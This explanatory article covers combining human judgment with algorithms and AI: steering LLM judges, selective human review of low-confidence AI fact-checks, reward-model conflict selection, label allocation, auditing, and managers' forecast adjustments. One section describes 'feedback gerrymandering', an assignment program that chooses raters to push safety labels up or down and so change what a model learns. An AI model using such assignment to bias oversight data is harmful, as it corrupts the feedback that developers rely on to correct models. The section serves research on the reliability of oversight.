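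A judge of this kind produces a probability for each point on the rating scale. Human-Residual Steering leaves the judge's parameters unchanged and adds a small correction to the numbers inside the network at one layer, which changes the probabilities it produces. A small added component predicts the correction for each item from the judge's internal state and initial ratings. This component trains on each rater's answer instead of an average, so it learns to spread the judge's probabilities when people disagree about an item. After training, it needs no human ratings for new items.

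Lyu and colleagues tested the steering method on 14 benchmarks, including ones for the coherence of summaries and the helpfulness of answers. They measured the distance between the judge's probabilities and the spread of human ratings on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and about 0.83 means no overlap. For their main judge, the average distance fell from 0.565 to 0.352. The best method that only recalibrated the judge's output achieved most of that improvement, reaching 0.377. Fine-tuning the judge did slightly better than steering, at 0.338, but trained about 88 times as many parameters.

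The corrected scores also made the difference estimator more useful. On two datasets where the researchers drew labels for about 10% of the items, the steered judge made those labels worth 38% and 39% more than they were alone. The uncorrected judge added 2% on one dataset and made the estimate 40% less efficient on the other, even with a tuned weight. The sampling probably caused that loss. Each item had an independent 10% chance of getting a label, so the number of labels varied from draw to draw, and Skalnes and Oberst show that this adds variance when the predictor is badly calibrated.

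These gains don't account for the human ratings used to train the correction. A developer who needs to estimate one average only once might do better to use all those ratings in the estimate. The correction also has to be trained on ratings of the same kind of task. Steering trained on one benchmark and tested on another still improved on the raw judge but did worse than the simple recalibration. On one dataset, every trained method also made the scores worse for at least 71% of the quarter of items that the original judge had rated most accurately. The judges were small open models, so it is unclear how much a stronger judge would gain.

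### Cases that look the same to an algorithm

Alur and colleagues use whole judgments to improve individual predictions in another way. They start with a class of algorithms, such as all the models a hospital could realistically use, and sort cases into groups within which none of those algorithms can predict the outcome much better than chance. Formally, the covariance between the outcome and any algorithm's prediction within a group must be at most a small number *α*. For each group, they fit a line to past cases that predicts the outcome from the human prediction alone. For a new case, they use its group's line to convert the person's prediction into a final one.

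They prove that in each group this method's mean squared error is lower than that of every algorithm in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between the human prediction and the outcome, minus an allowance of 2*α* for imperfect grouping. If the human prediction carries no information in some group, the line is flat and the method gives it no weight, so nobody has to say in advance where human judgment will help.

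The main test uses 500 chest X-rays, eight leading algorithms and three radiologists, with the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth. The three radiologists were no better overall than the algorithms at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms flagged 148 of the patients as having the condition, and the radiologists could distinguish some of the healthy patients in this group from the sick ones. The three radiologists cleared 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the healthy patients, and identified 84.0%, 72.6% and 93.4% of the sick ones, respectively.

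This doesn't mean the hospital should simply hand those patients to a radiologist. The percentages are consistent with 106 sick patients and 42 healthy ones, so an algorithm that says "yes" to everyone would be right 106 times, while the three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. Their answers are valuable when combined with what the algorithms already show. A patient in this group has a 72% chance of having the condition. If the first radiologist says "yes", that rises to 79%, and if she says "no", it falls to 49%. Using these two figures instead of a flat 72% lowers the mean squared error in the group by about 8%, though this was measured on the same patients the figures came from.

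The X-ray result is a problem for asking people only about private information. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, which the algorithms also had. They could truthfully have said "nothing" if asked what they knew that the algorithms didn't. Their advantage came from reading the same image differently, and they could show it only by giving a complete diagnosis.

In other settings people do have extra information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, for whom hospitals use a standard risk score. At most values of the score, physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients with that same score helped to predict which of them would come to harm. The physicians could examine the patients, whereas the score uses only nine recorded facts. The analysis needed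 nothing from the physicians beyond the decisions they had made anyway.

### Combining the model with one manager or many

When there are too few past cases to fit a line or estimate a weight, an organisation can average the two forecasts. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) tested combining them in five business forecasting situations. A combination of model and manager always beat either one alone. On average it raised *R*², the share of variation that the forecasts explain, by 0.09 over the better of the two, a gain of 16%. That implies a rise from about 0.56 to 0.65, which removes roughly a fifth of the unexplained variation. The paper also assessed a rule of thumb that weights the two forecasts equally.

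If the manager's and the model's forecasts have unrelated errors, their equally weighted average has a mean squared error equal to a quarter of the sum of their individual mean squared errors. The average is therefore more accurate than the model alone as long as the manager's mean squared error is less than three times the model's.

The calculation also shows the value of independence. Suppose each forecast has a mean squared error of 100. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error of 50. If the manager looks at the software's number first and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.6, the average has a mean squared error of 80, so most of the benefit of averaging is lost.

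People's errors can also be correlated because they share information. Suppose many managers in a chain forecast demand for a product, and the sales reports they have all read suggest 500 units when the right answer is 600. Half of them know only the reports and say 500. The others have also spoken to customers, and their private impressions are noisy but average 600. They sensibly give the reports and their own impressions equal weight, and say 550 on average. The overall average is 525, and asking a thousand more managers would not bring it closer to 600.

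This is the *shared-information problem*. *Neutral Pivoting* builds on a remedy that uses the second question from the previous section, which asks people to predict their peers' average answer. Managers who know only the reports will predict 500. The others realise that many colleagues lack private information and, in the formal model, predict 512.5 on average. The average of all these predictions is then about 506, nearly 19 units below the average forecast of 525. That gap shows the direction in which to adjust the forecast for private information, but the size of the adjustment still has to be decided.

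Palley and Soll's *minimal pivot* adds the gap once and gives 544. The *neutral pivot* adds it twice and gives 562.5. The ideal multiplier here is four, which gives exactly 600. But the ideal multiplier depends on how many managers have private information and how much weight they put on it, and head office doesn't know either. In the formal model, two is the largest multiplier that never does worse than the plain average in a large crowd.

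In data from twelve experiments, the neutral pivot had a smaller error than the plain average in all twelve and the smallest error of all the methods in eight. It reduced the typical error by 9% for guesses of the calories in pictured meals and by 12% for grocery prices. In a coin-flipping task whose design matched the formal model, it reduced the error by 27%.

A retailer with good software may not need the second question. If the software uses the same sales reports as the managers and forecasts 500, head office can subtract that from the managers' average of 525. With enough past weeks on file, head office can also estimate how much to multiply the gap by. It might find that a gap of 25 usually means sales will be 100 above the software's forecast. The managers still give only whole judgments.

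### The error that subtraction leaves behind

Supporters of the adjustment question have a good reply, which is that subtracting 500 from the manager's 590 leaves her random error about an ordinary week in the result, as the previous section showed. A more elaborate calculation doesn't solve the problem. Head office could predict her forecasts from past sales, price and season, and treat whatever is left over as her private knowledge. But if she misjudged the season only this week, that mistake would remain in what is left over, where head office couldn't tell it from knowledge of a promotion.

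Random error also limits the difference estimator. If a fifth of the variance in human labels comes from raters' inconsistency, then even if a model predicted everything else perfectly, the differences between its predictions and the labels would still have a fifth of the labels' variance. So 200 labels used with the model could never give a more precise estimate than 1,000 labels used alone. If people could state corrections more consistently than they rate whole answers, asking for corrections would raise that limit.

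How much this matters depends on what the answers are for. Random error fully affects a correction to one week's forecast, but averaging over many weeks reduces it, while a steady bias remains. Suppose whole forecasts have an error variance of 250 and adjustments only 25, as in the earlier illustration, but managers who see the software's number adjust by 5 units too little on average. For a single week, the adjustment's mean squared error is 25 + 5² = 50, far below 250. Averaged over nine weeks, the two methods are equally accurate, with a mean squared error of about 28. Over a year, the error falls to about 5 for whole forecasts but stays just above 25 for adjustments.

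Head office could find the 5-unit shortfall in its sales records and add it back, but a developer who collected only corrections to chatbot scores would usually have no evidence that the corrections all fell short.

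## The case for asking people only about selected items

If the retailer's software forecasts ordinary weeks well, asking the store manager about them wastes her time, whether the question is about the adjustment or the whole forecast. Head office could instead ask her "How many will sell?" only in promotion weeks. She would still give a complete forecast, but head office would need a way to tell in advance which of the software's forecasts are likely to be wrong.

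When answers are simply right or wrong, the gain in overall accuracy is

share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − the model's accuracy on them)

People who are worse than the model overall can still improve the result if they do better than it on the items they receive.

### Using the AI's confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach on fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024, and trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater, a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining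 runs that gave that verdict, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters, 475 online workers with no special training in fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, still below the AI.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone, or about 30 more correct sentences.

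Even perfect human raters would have brought overall accuracy to only 93.5%, because about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in the 1,638 sentences it kept. Sending the raters those sentences too would have lowered accuracy, since the AI was right on about 92% of them and the human majority on about 82%.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

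### What to show the raters

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. They ran ten versions of the task, each with a separate group of about 72 raters on average. One group worked without help. The others saw either different combinations of the AI's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, or two AI arguments for opposite verdicts.

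Only the combination of search results and quoted evidence clearly helped, raising individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the opposing arguments, and neither differed significantly from accuracy without help.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why adding that verdict didn't help. The 45% in the table is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

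| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning relied on them too much. They did much better than unaided raters when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score, but no evidence or reasoning, also made raters significantly worse on the sentences the AI got wrong. Offering them a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy didn't solve the problem. Over-reliance is especially harmful when low-confidence items are selected, because the AI is wrong on about four in ten of them.

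The researchers repeated the evidence version with more raters to get enough answers for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

By a later round, raters had clearly improved with practice. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Sending people the low-confidence items still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3% for unaided majority votes. A developer using such a system would therefore need to retest the assistance as raters improve. The threshold also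 needs retesting when the AI rater changes, and much stronger models than Gemini 1.5 Pro are now available.

### Selecting items where two models disagree

When developers train a language model with a reward model, disagreement between the two is another possible warning sign. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) compares the *base policy*, the language model before this training, with the *proxy reward*, an imperfect reward model that stands in for human preferences.

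Their method samples several responses to each prompt. For each response it takes the reward and the logarithm of the probability that the base policy assigns to it, and expresses both in standard deviations from their averages for that prompt. The conflict score is the size of the gap:

conflict = |standardised reward − standardised log-probability|

A response with a reward 1.5 standard deviations above average and a log-probability 0.5 standard deviations below average has a conflict score of 2. The method also checks how closely the two models' rankings of the responses match. People review the prompts with high average conflict and poorly matching rankings, and their feedback is used to retrain the reward model before the language model is trained.

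For the safety experiment, the researchers trained the base policy on seven categories of harm and the proxy reward on eight, with only one in common, so that the two models had different gaps in their knowledge. A separate reward model then scored the results, with lower scores meaning safer responses. The average score was 3.92 with no extra feedback, −0.64 with feedback on randomly chosen responses and −2.90 with feedback on the same number of high-conflict ones. In a similar experiment on helpfulness, where higher is better, the corresponding scores were −2.32, 1.03 and 3.36.

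These results are from the strictest threshold in each experiment. The paper treats the improvement at stricter thresholds, which select fewer items, as evidence that the method finds the important ones. But random selections of the same size also did best at the strictest threshold, so only the gap between conflict-based and random selection supports selecting by conflict. The experiments show that the choice of items can matter a great deal. But the feedback came from another reward model or from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rather than from people, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge the high-conflict items.

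### Giving some questions more labels

Selection can be a matter of degree. Suppose a company wants the average human answer to each of several survey questions, and an AI predicts the answers. With the best weight on those predictions, the corrected average for a question with *n* human labels has a variance of about *A*/*n*, where *A* is the residual variance, the part of the variance in human answers that the predictions don't explain.

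*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) divides a fixed budget of labels using a standard rule from survey statistics. If all the questions matter equally and all labels cost the same, each question should get labels in proportion to √*A*, the square root of its residual variance. With 300 labels and two questions whose residual variances are 4 and 1, the rule gives them 200 and 100 labels. The two averages then have a total variance of 4/200 + 1/100 = 0.030, compared with 0.033 for an equal split. Dividing the labels 240 to 60, in proportion to the variances themselves, also gives 0.033, so giving the difficult question too many labels can cancel the gain.

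The residual variances are unknown at the start, so the method estimates them as answers arrive. It uses a deliberately high estimate for questions with few labels, so that a misleading early sample doesn't leave a difficult question with too few. In simulations, this matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. In the 68-question survey from the previous section, the saving was at most 4.5%. The largest residual variance there was about ten times the smallest, but the number of labels should be proportional to the square root of the variance, so the most difficult question should get only about three times as many labels as the easiest.

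High residual variance doesn't necessarily mean the AI is predicting badly. The survey's respondents had answered the same questions before, and their two sets of answers scored 0.817 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI's predictions scored 0.757 against the later answers, so much of what it failed to predict may have been people's own inconsistency. A constant error adds nothing to the residual variance, but a few labels are enough to reveal it, and Ye and colleagues collect at least three for every question.

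### Confident errors

Selecting by confidence can work even if the scores are too high, as long as answers with lower scores are wrong more often. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) asked recent models to state the probability that their answers were correct. Answers with higher stated confidence were generally more accurate. But on a benchmark of questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, by 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by almost 60 for the worst. A developer who assumed that "90% confident" meant 90% accurate would accept far more errors than expected.

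It also seems easier to get a good confidence score from a model that needs less help. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests a similar system in which a small AI judge passes its least confident decisions to a stronger one. On the LLMBar benchmark, a weak first judge had to pass 80% of the items to the stronger judge to come within a point of its accuracy, while a better first judge did so by passing only 10%.

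Even a generally reliable score will miss mistakes that the model learned from its training labels. RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, has frequent, systematic labelling errors because nobody properly defined the boundaries between categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that a model trained on the collection learns the wrong convention and assigns high confidence to the wrong labels. A reviewer who checked only low-confidence labels would miss many of these errors.

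Comparing several models may not expose such errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 12 errors on one dataset that an AI judge made with at least 0.89 confidence. Three other AI judges gave the same wrong answer in 33 of 36 verdicts, whereas about 18 would be expected if their errors were independent. Conflict-based selection has a similar weakness, because a response that both the policy and the reward model wrongly favour has a low conflict score.

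### Bias from choosing who rates what

Whoever selects the items may also decide which person sees each one, and this can change what a model learns even if everyone answers honestly. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example with two raters, Alice and Bob. Alice is more likely than Bob to call an answer about health unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call an answer about politics unsafe. If Alice rates the health answer and Bob the political one, both answers are more likely to get an "unsafe" label than if they swap. Each person rates one answer either way, so a count of who took part would show no difference.

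The researchers simulated this with existing datasets in which people had rated many of the same items. An assignment program used each person's past ratings to predict their answers to new items, then chose who would rate each item to push the ratings up or down. It had to keep each person's workload and the number of raters per item fixed, and in the safety data it also had to preserve the mix of demographic groups. The training procedure stayed the same.

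In one test with 104 raters of chatbot safety, the trained model flagged 72.4% of new conversations as unsafe, compared with 15.6% when assignments ignored past ratings. A second split of the same data gave a much smaller shift, from 0% to 5.0%. Results for a larger set of safety ratings were less clear, and in one design the direction of the effect depended on which neutral assignments the researchers used for comparison.

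The effect was more consistent for ratings of road hazards in videos. Models trained on the upward and downward assignments differed by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale. When a rule that ignored past ratings set half of the assignments, the difference fell to 2.8 points and no ratings were lost.

The assignment program was designed to bias the results, which most developers don't intend to do. But a developer could accidentally introduce a weaker bias of the same kind, for instance by sending medical answers to the raters who have judged them most strictly in the past. Choosing raters at random from those qualified to judge each item would avoid this.

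### Checking a random sample of the rest

The items a developer selects are not representative of the whole set. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a developer who looked only at the 280 selected sentences would conclude that the AI was right 60.5% of the time, when its true accuracy was 87.7%. The developer would also learn nothing about the 125 errors in the other sentences. To find out how common such errors are, people have to check a random sample of the unselected items.

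About 7.6% of the unselected sentences were wrong, so a random sample of 300 of them would contain about 23 errors. The sample would be large enough to estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. It would also give the developer confident errors to study and supply the random labels that the difference estimator needs.

A very small sample can be falsely reassuring. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), reviewers confirmed 35 of the AI's 40 least confident answers and all 24 answers in a random sample of the others. But the error rate among those others could still be as high as about 12% without any errors appearing in 24 checks, and that is roughly the rate the reviewers found among the least confident answers.

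Checking selected items can be combined with checking a random sample. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), people reviewed all 35 records with low-confidence AI labels and a random sample of 293 records. They removed 82% of the low-confidence labels, but only about 4% of the labels in the random sample. The researchers used only the random sample to estimate the errors in the 849 unreviewed records.

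A developer can also use random checks to adjust the confidence threshold over time. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which people check every decision below the threshold and a random share of those above it. Suppose they check 5% of the confident decisions, and the developer accepts missing 10% of all errors. Each error they find among the confident decisions then represents about 20 errors, 19 of which were missed. Finding one raises the threshold sharply, while each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. The threshold settles when people find about 170 errors below it for every one they find above it. Those 170 errors and the estimated 20 above the threshold total 190, of which 19, or 10%, are missed.

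The method works even with badly calibrated confidence scores, although people have to check more decisions when the scores are poor. In tests on AI judges that screen for unsafe responses, the share of errors that went undetected was close to the target on one benchmark. On another, it was slightly above the target for two of the three versions of the method.

However, Gibbs and colleagues assume that the person checking is always right. The online workers in Jain and colleagues' first round were much less accurate. If their majority votes were right on 82% of the unselected sentences, both where the AI was right and where it was wrong, they would disagree with the AI on about 23% of them. The developer would then think the AI's error rate was three times as high as it was. Checking that sample would take better raters, such as the trained fact-checkers who supplied the correct labels.

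## What happens when managers adjust statistical forecasts

In many companies, nobody tells the store manager which weeks' forecasts to review. She sees the software's forecast of 500 and decides whether to change it. If she does, the company uses her number. The company records the software's forecast, her forecast and the eventual sales, so researchers can calculate the residual and the adjustment for every product and period.

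These records are a harsher test of adjustments than Ibrahim, Kim and Tong's experiments. The people who make the adjustments, usually called demand planners, can change a forecast for any reason, including a feeling that it looks wrong. The company also applies each adjustment in full, whereas an algorithm could learn to give it less weight.

### Four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and the matching sales figures from four companies based in Britain. Three were manufacturers that forecast monthly: a drug company, a food company and a maker of own-label cleaning products. The fourth was a national retailer that forecast weekly.

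Planners at the manufacturers changed 61% to 92% of the software's forecasts, according to an earlier working paper on the same companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). The retailer's staff changed 8% in one product group and 14% in another. Because the retailer supplied most of the data, the share for all four companies was only 19%. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) explain in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that four people at the retailer had over 26,000 forecasts to get through each week. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

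Many of the changes were tiny, as if planners wanted to show that they had looked at the forecasts. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then get tired and accept the rest as they are.

The study's main measure of accuracy is the *mean absolute percentage error*, which divides the size of each miss by actual sales and averages the results. If the store sells 620 units and the forecast was 500, the error is 120/620, or 19%. At the three manufacturers, adjustments lowered this error by 3.6 percentage points on average. But in the working paper's figures, raising a forecast and lowering one had opposite effects on the error.

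| Adjusted forecasts | Number | Software's error | Error after adjustment | Share adjusted in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

If the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been about 9 points instead of 3.6. This figure is an average over all the forecasts that planners adjusted, with the raised ones put back to the software's number. Fildes and Goodwin write that the improvement would have been over 20 points, but that is the gain on the lowered forecasts alone. Few companies could operate under a rule that forbids planners to raise forecasts.

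More than a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments were wrong-sided. These do the most harm because they always add their full size to the error. An adjustment in the right direction reduces the error as long as it is less than twice the residual. If the software's forecast is 120 units too low, for example, adding any amount under 240 units helps. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that removing half of the wrong-sided upward adjustments would improve accuracy by 7 percentage points.

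When planners raised a forecast straight after a wrong-sided adjustment, they were wrong-sided again 43% of the time. Some of the first adjustments might only have been early, as when a planner is right that a promotion will raise sales but wrong about the month. But in those cases the next month's adjustment should be wrong-sided less often than that.

### Optimism, and a flaw in the measure

Fildes and Goodwin think misplaced optimism is the most likely explanation. Planners who estimate the effect of a promotion hear about it from colleagues in sales and marketing, who tend to be enthusiastic. Planners are more realistic about bad news.

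Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast between upward and downward adjustments, though. Suppose the statistical forecast is 500 units in each of two weeks, and sales are 600 in the first week and 400 in the second. If a manager raises both forecasts to 600, she removes a miss of 100 units in the first week (17% of sales) and adds 100 units to the miss in the second (25% of sales). The total miss in units doesn't change, but the average percentage error gets worse. If she lowers both forecasts to 400 instead, the average percentage error improves, again with no change in the total miss in units.

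*Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) shows that whether managers' adjustments seem to help can depend on how error is measured. At one distributor of consumer goods, forecasts that managers had raised had a mean percentage error of 26.1%, compared with 26.0% for the software's forecasts, so raising them seemed useless. But when the researchers compared the average miss in units for each product before and after adjustment, they found that raising forecasts reduced the error by about 12% and lowering them reduced it by about 20%.

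The share of wrong-sided adjustments is a simple count, so this flaw doesn't affect it. Upward adjustments were also larger than downward ones. At the manufacturers in the four-company study, the median increase was 20% of the software's forecast and the median cut was 14%. The means were 58% and 22%, so a minority of increases must have been very large. Increases have no upper limit, whereas a planner can't cut a forecast by more than 100%.

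### The retailer's forecasts

Raising a forecast at the retailer doubled its error, from 32% to 65%, and 83% of the increases were either too large or in the wrong direction. The researchers found that staff were often estimating a level that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out, instead of the sales they expected.

Suppose weekly sales of a product average 500 units, with a standard deviation of 50. A shop that wants enough stock for 95% of weeks needs about 582 units. Someone who enters 582 as the sales forecast has chosen a sensible amount of stock, but that forecast will be too high in 95 weeks out of 100.

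The retailer's figures fit this explanation. Among the forecasts that staff raised, the software's median error was zero, so sales fell below its forecast about as often as they rose above it. Anyone who adds a safety margin to such forecasts will appear to adjust in the wrong direction about half the time, and 50.6% of the retailer's increases were wrong-sided.

The practice still caused problems. The staff called their numbers forecasts, so other managers could easily mistake them for expected sales. Nobody had worked out how much risk of running out of stock was worth accepting. The same person also adjusted for promotions and safety stock in one step, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which adjustment was wrong.

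Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, report that forecasters often build stock targets into their forecasts even when explicitly told not to. In earlier experiments, people did this even though they earned more for accurate forecasts. Fahimnia and colleagues then tested 313 people, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, with sales data modelled on two Australian companies. During promotions, people over-forecast more when the target for avoiding empty shelves was high. A retailer could withhold the target from the person who forecasts sales and have software add the safety stock afterwards.

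The software also forecast poorly. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have given a lower average percentage error than either the software's forecasts or the adjusted ones. Some companies had made their software's forecasts worse by giving it too little history. Forecasters at one never used data more than three years old, because "back then the trends were different", and some methods were fitted to only six months of sales. Some adjustments were therefore probably attempts to repair a bad forecast rather than to add private information to a good one.

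### Six datasets

Four companies are too few to show what usually happens. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in a common framework. Adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They also reduced bias, the tendency to forecast too high or too low, for only just over half.

The three researchers gave more detail in a 2023 article in the Dutch statistics magazine STAtOR, based on an earlier version of the paper. The data came from 16 companies or business units. Adjustments improved accuracy for 84% of products at a brewer, which had only 32 products in the data, and for 17% at a retail distribution centre. Only two of the 16 improved both accuracy and bias. Because the results vary so much, an average over companies is a poor guide to any one of them, and a company would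 need to check its own records.

The direction of the adjustment mattered here too. Lowering a forecast typically reduced bias by 38% and improved accuracy by 15%, while raising one had no effect on bias and made accuracy 9% worse. The accuracy figures compare errors in units, which avoids the flaw of percentage errors, so they suggest that upward adjustments do reduce accuracy in most of these companies. Large cuts did better than small ones, except when the planner cut the forecast to zero, which was seriously harmful. Large increases generally did more damage than small ones.

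According to the STAtOR article, 23% of upward adjustments and 14% of downward ones went the wrong way, typically more than doubling the error. Another 9% of upward adjustments and 4% of downward ones went the right way but too far. These four figures add up to 50%, roughly the overall failure rate reported in the article, so they may be shares of all adjustments. In that case, the failure rate within each direction would be higher.

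### What prompts an adjustment

In the reanalysis, the researchers also examined what leads planners to adjust forecasts. If planners act on private information, they should adjust more often when the software's forecast is going to be badly wrong. The researchers used the software's residual as a stand-in for information planners might have had, and found only a weak association between it and the decision to adjust.

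Other factors predicted adjustments better. Planners were more likely to change a forecast if they had changed the previous one or if the software predicted a fall in sales. They were more likely to raise a forecast if they had raised the last one, and to lower it if the last adjusted forecast had been much too high. The size of an adjustment depended more on the size of the software's forecast and of the previous adjustment than on the residual.

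The residual is a crude proxy because much of it is chance variation. If knowable events account for a quarter of the variance in the residuals, even perfect adjustments would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the residuals. Repeating an adjustment can also be sensible, for example when a promotion runs for two months. But chance variation doesn't explain why a fall in the software's forecast would prompt people to change it. The researchers conclude that planners often responded to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

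That counts against asking people only for the adjustment, which assumes that an adjustment consists mostly of private information. But the planners in these companies were trying to produce a number that looked right, not to report only their private information. A manager who wants the number to look right will bring in her own reading of past sales, whether or not the software has already used them.

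### Why large adjustments do better

At the manufacturers in the four-company study, larger adjustments improved accuracy more than smaller ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners usually make a large change only when they have reliable information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. A small change may be a tweak, or a hedge by a planner who doesn't fully trust the information.

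The manufacturers' larger adjustments were more often in the right direction than their smaller ones. The researchers split the adjustments at the median size and found that 74% of the larger increases were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller increases. For cuts, the shares were 79% and 63%.

Another of their findings also suggests that the adjustments reflected real news. Adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement in sales reduced the median percentage error by 6 points after a rise and 12 points after a fall, while adjustments against it made little difference. The researchers suspect that the event behind the adjustment had often already begun to affect sales. The software may also have been slow to pick up changes that were clear from the latest figures.

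If the size of an adjustment is a sign of good information, telling planners to make bigger adjustments won't help, because it doesn't give them better information. Suppose planners make 100 small increases of 10 units, each on a hunch, and the software's forecast was 20 units too low in 55 of these cases and 20 too high in the other 45. The software's forecasts have a mean squared error of 400. The increases raise it to 460, and doubling them to 20 units raises it to 720. The best increase to apply in every case would have been 2 units, which would lower the error only to 396.

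Large adjustments may also overshoot. Both the working paper and Davydenko and colleagues found that systematic error grows with the size of the adjustment. A planner who raises a forecast by 100 when 60 was right still cuts the error from 60 to 40, so large adjustments can help on average even if they are too large.

### Accuracy and profit

A more accurate forecast doesn't always make more money. If a missed sale costs $6 and an unsold unit costs $2, as before, ordering 50 units too few costs $300 and ordering 50 too many costs $100. A planner who raised every forecast a little could therefore increase profit while making the forecasts less accurate. The retailer's inflated forecasts might have worked well as stock levels, but the company had never checked whether they left it with too much stock or too little.

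Two field experiments measured profit directly, and their results seem to conflict. In the car parts experiment described earlier, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, adjusting the inputs to an inventory algorithm raised profits. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied merchants who could override a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides reduced profit on average but increased it for products in the growth stage, when sales are still climbing.

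The difference may depend on whether people adjust the forecast or the final decision. If a manager changes only the forecast, the algorithm still calculates how much stock to hold, including the safety margin, but overriding the final decision replaces that calculation too. People at the retailer in the four-company study badly confused forecasting with deciding how much to stock. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

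The studies agree more about which products benefit. In the car parts chain, the gain was larger for products with less historical data. For a product in its growth stage, much of the sales history no longer reflects current sales. In both cases the software has less useful data, so a person can add more. A company that wanted to limit adjustments could start by allowing them for new and fast-growing products.

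### Correcting adjustments afterwards

If planners make the same mistakes repeatedly, a company can estimate those mistakes from its records and correct for them. For example, head office might look up the last five times a manager raised a forecast and compare each adjustment with the residual.

| Her adjustment | Residual | Error after her full adjustment | Error after half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
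| +40 | −20 | −60 | −40 |
| +60 | +40 | −20 | +10 |
| +80 | +50 | −30 | +10 |
| +100 | +40 | −60 | −10 |
| +120 | +70 | −50 | +10 |

The manager's increases were too large every time, and the first should have been a decrease. To find the best weight, head office fits a line through zero that predicts the residual from the adjustment. It multiplies each adjustment by its residual, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared adjustments, which gives 18,000/36,000 = 0.5. The next time she says "up by 100", head office adds 50.

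The mean squared error over these five weeks is 2,200 with her full adjustments, 2,200 with none, and 400 with half of each adjustment. Her adjustments contained useful information but were too large, though someone who compared only the first two errors might conclude that she knows nothing. The improvement would probably be smaller on new weeks, since head office chose the one-half weight to fit these five.

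The correction also makes the forecast worse when her information is unusually good. In the promotion week from the opening example, the residual was +120 and she said +100, so halving her answer would increase the error from 20 units to 70.

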